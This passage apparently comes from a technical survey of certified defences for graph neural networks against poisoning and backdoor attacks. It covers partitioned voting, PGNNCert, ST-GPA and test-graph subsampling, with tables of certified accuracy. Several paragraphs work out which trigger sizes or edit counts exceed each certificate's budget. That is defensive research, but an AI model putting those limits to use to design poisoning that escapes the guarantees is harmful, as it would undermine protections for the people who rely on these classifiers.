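where $f_D$ is the classifier that results from training on the data $D$. Unlike a defence that has only withstood the known attacks, a certificate also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, including a reinforcement-learning agent with unlimited training runs.

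The proof applies only up to the budget, and it shows that the prediction stays the same, not that it is correct. A model that gives every graph the same label, whatever its training data, is certified at every budget. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test graphs that the model labels correctly with a certificate that covers a given budget.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) calls voting the most popular way to get provable robustness against poisoning. The trainer fits many classifiers to different parts or random samples of the data and takes the majority label.

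### One poisoned graph, one vote

The simplest version divides the training graphs into $k$ groups with no graph in common, trains one classifier on each group, and lets the classifiers vote on each test graph. Levine and Feizi introduced it for images in 2021. A poisoned graph belongs to one group, so it can change only one classifier. At worst, that classifier's vote moves from the winning label to the runner-up, which shortens the lead by two. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the prediction is safe against

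$$r \le \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - \tau}{2} \right\rfloor$$

poisoned graphs, where $\tau$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. A vote of 15 to 6 can absorb four poisoned graphs.

The proof requires training to be deterministic, with fixed random seeds, so that a group without poisoned graphs produces exactly the same classifier as before. It also requires that the attacker cannot influence how graphs are assigned to groups. If the assignment depends on a graph's contents, altering the graph can move it from one group to another, which can change two votes instead of one.

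The 2021 agent altered up to ten of 150 artificial graphs. Resisting ten poisoned graphs requires a lead of 21 votes (20 if ties go to the original winner), so the trainer needs at least 21 groups. With 21 groups, each has about seven graphs and the vote must be unanimous. But the dataset has eight types of graph, so seven graphs can't include one of each. If the groups are random, any given type is missing from about 39% of them, so about eight of the 21 classifiers would be voting on a type they had never trained on. Ten groups of 15 graphs would do better. If each classifier recognised every type in its group, the lead would be about seven votes, which is enough to resist three poisoned graphs.

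A larger dataset helps against a fixed number of poisoned graphs but not against a fixed poisoning rate. If the attacker alters a share $\varepsilon$ of $N$ graphs, the trainer needs about $2\varepsilon N$ groups, so each group has at most $1/(2\varepsilon)$ graphs. That is ten graphs at the 5% rate common in backdoor experiments and 50 at 1%, however large the dataset is. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a CIFAR-10 result in which 1,000 groups of 50 images gave a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 changed labels, or 0.8% of the training set.

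### PGNNCert: splitting the graphs themselves

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* introduces PGNNCert, which gives each group only a piece of every training graph.

1. Apply a hash function (a fixed rule that scrambles its input into a number) to the numbers of the two nodes that an edge joins. This assigns the edge to one of $S$ pieces, with $S = 60$ by default for graph classification.
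2. Cut every training graph into its 60 pieces, remove nodes that have no edges in a piece, and copy the graph's label to each piece.
3. Train classifier $i$ on piece $i$ of every training graph.
4. Cut the test graph in the same way, let classifier $i$ vote on piece $i$, and take the majority.

Adding or deleting one edge changes one piece and therefore at most one classifier. Let $E_+$ and $E_-$ be the edges the attacker adds and deletes, and $E_V$ all the edges attached to nodes that the attacker adds, deletes or gives new features. The theorem states that the prediction for an unaltered test graph stays the same if

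$$|E_+| + |E_-| + |E_V| \;\le\; \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - \tau}{2} \right\rfloor$$

With 60 classifiers, the right-hand side is at most 30. This version, PGNNCert-E, is weak against new nodes with many edges. The other version, PGNNCert-N, treats each edge as two directed edges and puts all edges leaving a node into the same piece. Adding, deleting or altering a node then changes at most one vote, however many edges the node has.

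The budget covers the whole training set. The experiments trained on half of each dataset. For PROTEINS, that is about 556 graphs with about 40,000 edges, so ten edits change about 0.025% of the edges. The table gives certified accuracy (%) against edge edits. Bagging, the baseline, trains each classifier on a random sample of whole training graphs.

| Dataset | Method | No edits | 5 edits | 10 edits | 15 edits |
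|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | Bagging | 75.6 | 20.5 | 0 | 0 |
| PROTEINS | PGNNCert-E | 74.4 | 51.8 | 26.0 | 0 |
| PROTEINS | PGNNCert-N | 77.8 | 47.4 | 10.2 | 0 |
| D&D | Bagging | 78.5 | 31.1 | 0 | 0 |
| D&D | PGNNCert-E | 79.2 | 57.8 | 33.0 | 6.3 |
| D&D | PGNNCert-N | 77.1 | 34.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

PGNNCert clearly beats bagging at five and ten edits, but bagging's guarantee is measured in altered graphs. Five edits presumably count as five graphs, and the guarantee would hold even if the attacker had completely rewritten each one.

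From five edits onwards, every certified accuracy in the table is lower than the score from always choosing the larger class, which needs no certificate and gets about 60% on PROTEINS and 59% on D&D. A baseline that ignores edges, which no GNN beat on either dataset in earlier tests, would also keep its full accuracy however many edges were changed. Of the datasets with published figures, only CIFAR-10, with its images converted to graphs, gives a clearly useful result. It has ten equal classes, so always choosing one would score 10%, while PGNNCert-N had a certified accuracy of 63.6% with no edits, 49.8% with three and 11.3% with five.

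Splitting the graphs also lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat. An average PROTEINS graph has 73 edges, so each of its 60 pieces has about one, but accuracy fell only from 82% to 81% with PGNNCert-E and to 78% with PGNNCert-N. On the AIDS molecules, accuracy fell from 99% to 88% with PGNNCert-E and to 96% with PGNNCert-N. An average AIDS molecule has 16 bonds, so under PGNNCert-E at least 44 of the 60 classifiers receive a graph with no edges. The paper's main limitation is the need to train 60 classifiers, although this can be done in parallel.

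PGNNCert would give little protection against most of the poisoning attacks on graph classifiers described earlier. The 2021 agent's ten-node insertion adds about 34 edges, so altering a single graph already exceeds PGNNCert-E's limit of 30. Under PGNNCert-N the insertion counts as ten nodes, so the guarantee could hold against three insertions if the vote were unanimous. Dividing whole graphs into groups instead limits each insertion's effect to one vote. PGNNCert is the better choice when an attacker makes a few small edits in many different graphs.

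The certificate also assumes that the labels are genuine. Every piece carries its graph's label, so changing one label alters the training data of all 60 classifiers. The guarantee therefore does not cover backdoor attacks that relabel their poisoned graphs. When each group contains whole graphs, a relabelled graph can affect only one vote.

### When the training data is a single graph

Gosch and colleagues show that partitioning fails on typical node classification datasets because labels and edges are too sparse to divide. With 281 groups on the Cora-ML citation network, each group had an average of about four labelled papers to cover seven topics. Even with 80 groups, the vote was right only about 40% of the time, compared with 79% for a single GNN trained on all the labels.

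Dividing the edges fails in a different way. Above about 50 groups, hardly any papers in a group still have a neighbour, and a GNN without edges is an ordinary neural network that classifies each paper separately. Such a network is already immune to edge edits and scores 74% on Cora-ML, while the vote scored lower than that beyond about 30 groups. Gosch and colleagues found the same problem with PGNNCert, whose certified accuracy against edge edits was below the edge-free network's on every node classification dataset they tried.

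Their own method, ST-GPA, lets each group enlarge its data before the final training.

1. For labels, spread the group's known labels along the edges of the graph and keep the 50 most confident guesses per class as extra training labels.
2. Train a GNN on the enlarged set and add its most confident predictions in the same way.
3. For edges, train a GNN on the group's few edges, then join pairs of nodes that it confidently puts in the same class. The number of added edges can be up to 20 times the number in the original graph.
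4. Train the group's final classifier on the result and take the majority vote as before.

The proof still holds because each group generates its extra data only from its own share of the labels or edges. A poisoned label can cause wrong guesses in its own group but can't affect the other groups.

ST-GPA typically restored the accuracy of the vote to between 70% and 80%, and certified accuracy then fell more slowly as the budget grew. The gain against edge edits is smaller than it appears, because the edge-free network already reaches 74% on Cora-ML and only accuracy above that is useful. On the smaller datasets, certifying labels and edges together gave hardly any usable guarantee against even one change. The method also depends on neighbours sharing a class. In tests on artificial graphs, it began to help once 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class.

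A model may be more robust than its certificate guarantees. Gosch and colleagues attacked the vote with edge edits computed against a single GNN and found that accuracy hardly changed. But the attack wasn't designed for a vote, and they describe attacks tailored to partitioned training as an open problem.

### Why separate graphs are easier to divide

A collection of graphs avoids both of these problems, because separate graphs share no edges to cut and each has its own label. Splitting 3,699 NCI1 training molecules into 21 groups gives each group about 176 complete, labelled molecules. The only loss is that each classifier trains on fewer graphs. This hurts most on small datasets with many classes, such as ENZYMES, which has 600 graphs, so each of 21 groups would have about five graphs per class.

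The same self-training idea might recover some of this loss. Chemists have far more molecules without lab results than with them. Each group's classifier could label a shared pool of the untested molecules and train on its most confident predictions. The certificate would still hold if the attacker had no access to the pool. Gosch and colleagues tested only node classification, so it is unknown whether this would work for whole graphs.

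### Randomised subsampling of the test graph

Partitioning protects predictions for unaltered test graphs. To protect test graphs that contain a trigger, Zhang and colleagues applied randomised subsampling, a method for certifying classifiers of binary data, to a graph's node pairs. For each test graph, the defence draws 100 random samples, each containing 10% of the node pairs. It keeps only the edges among the sampled pairs, classifies each resulting graph, and takes a majority vote over the 100 predictions.

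The certificate comes from the chance that a sample misses the trigger. Suppose the graph has $s$ node pairs, each sample contains $z$ of them, and the trigger changes $R$ pairs. A sample misses all the changed pairs with probability

$$q = \binom{s-R}{z} \Big/ \binom{s}{z}$$

Samples that miss the trigger get the same label as before. If the winning label originally had probability $p$ over random samples, and a sample misses the trigger with probability $q$, the trigger can lower the label's probability to $p - (1 - q)$ at worst. The prediction can't change if this bound is above $1/2$, which means $q > 1.5 - p$. A trigger with $T$ nodes changes at most $T(T-1)/2$ pairs, so the formula gives the largest certified trigger size for each test graph.

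In an average Twitter graph of 63 nodes, each sample contains 196 of the 1,953 node pairs, and $q$ is about $0.9^R$. Even if all 100 samples receive the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that $p$ is at least 0.933. The guarantee then requires $q$ to exceed 0.567, which allows at most five changed pairs. A four-node trigger can change six, so the largest certified trigger has three nodes, while the default attack uses 13. Zhang and colleagues also found that every certified size on Twitter was below 10% of the average graph's nodes. Sampling 1% of the pairs would raise the limit to about ten nodes, but each sample would keep only about ten of the graph's roughly 1,000 edges.

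In practice, the defence worked against some triggers much larger than the certified size. With the 13-node trigger, it lowered the attack success rate on Twitter by 39 percentage points and accuracy by 2. A sample includes only about a tenth of the trigger's pairs, which may be too few for the model to recognise the trigger. When the trigger grew to 30% of the average graph, the defence lowered the success rate by less than a point.

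The classifier also has to train on subsampled graphs. When it trained on whole graphs, the vote was right on only 48% of clean test graphs in a two-class task, and the attack success rate was 97%, probably because the model labelled almost everything "genuine". With subsampled training graphs, clean accuracy was 71% and the attack success rate was 35%.

In later tests, subsampling often lowered accuracy too much. Xi and colleagues subsampled both edges and node features to defend against GTA, and found a trade-off between resistance to the attack and clean accuracy. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (2024) reports the same trade-off for node classifiers when the defence drops 70% or 80% of the edges. For a classifier that looks for malicious circuits in chip designs, *PoisonedGNN* (2023) found that subsampling reduced clean accuracy by around 75% while the attack always succeeded.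 That success rate is weak evidence that the trigger still worked, since a classifier this damaged may miss malicious circuits without one.

Khan and colleagues tested BadImplant against a different kind of smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to node features, and report that the attack withstood it. This noise leaves the trigger's edges in place. They also group fine-pruning with the certified defences, although it has no proven guarantee.

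### Splitting the test graph, and combining guarantees

Random samples overlap, so one changed edge can affect many votes. For graph classifiers, GNNCert instead divides the test graph into separate pieces, so each changed edge can affect at most one vote and the guarantee holds with certainty rather than 99.9% confidence. The guarantee covers changes to edges or to node features, but according to *AGNNCert* (2025) it doesn't cover added nodes.

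Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses*, apply the idea to models that several data owners train together without pooling their graphs. They assume that the model may already have a backdoor. Their defence cuts each test graph into pieces that share no edges or node features, and takes a vote over the model's predictions for the pieces. On the Bitcoin graphs, certified accuracy against any trigger that changes up to 13 nodes and edges was 44% with 30 pieces and 58% with 50. Ordinary accuracy was 73%, but guessing would score about 50% if the classes are as balanced as in Zhang and colleagues' version of the data.

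The defence did much better against the researchers' own backdoor than these figures guarantee. On all six datasets, none of the test graphs that had triggered the backdoor still received the attacker's label, and the vote correctly labelled at least 92% of the triggered graphs that the model had classified correctly without the trigger. The triggers had only three to five nodes, and the researchers had not designed the attack to survive the splitting.

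A full guarantee against backdoors would have to cover changes to the training and test graphs together. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) does this for images by combining partitioned training with random noise at test time, and tests the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10. PGNNCert-E could probably be extended more simply. An edge edit in the test graph changes one classifier's input, and an edit in a training graph changes one classifier, so both could count against the same budget of at most 30 edits. The default Twitter trigger would exceed that budget, since it changes about 38 node pairs in the test graph alone.
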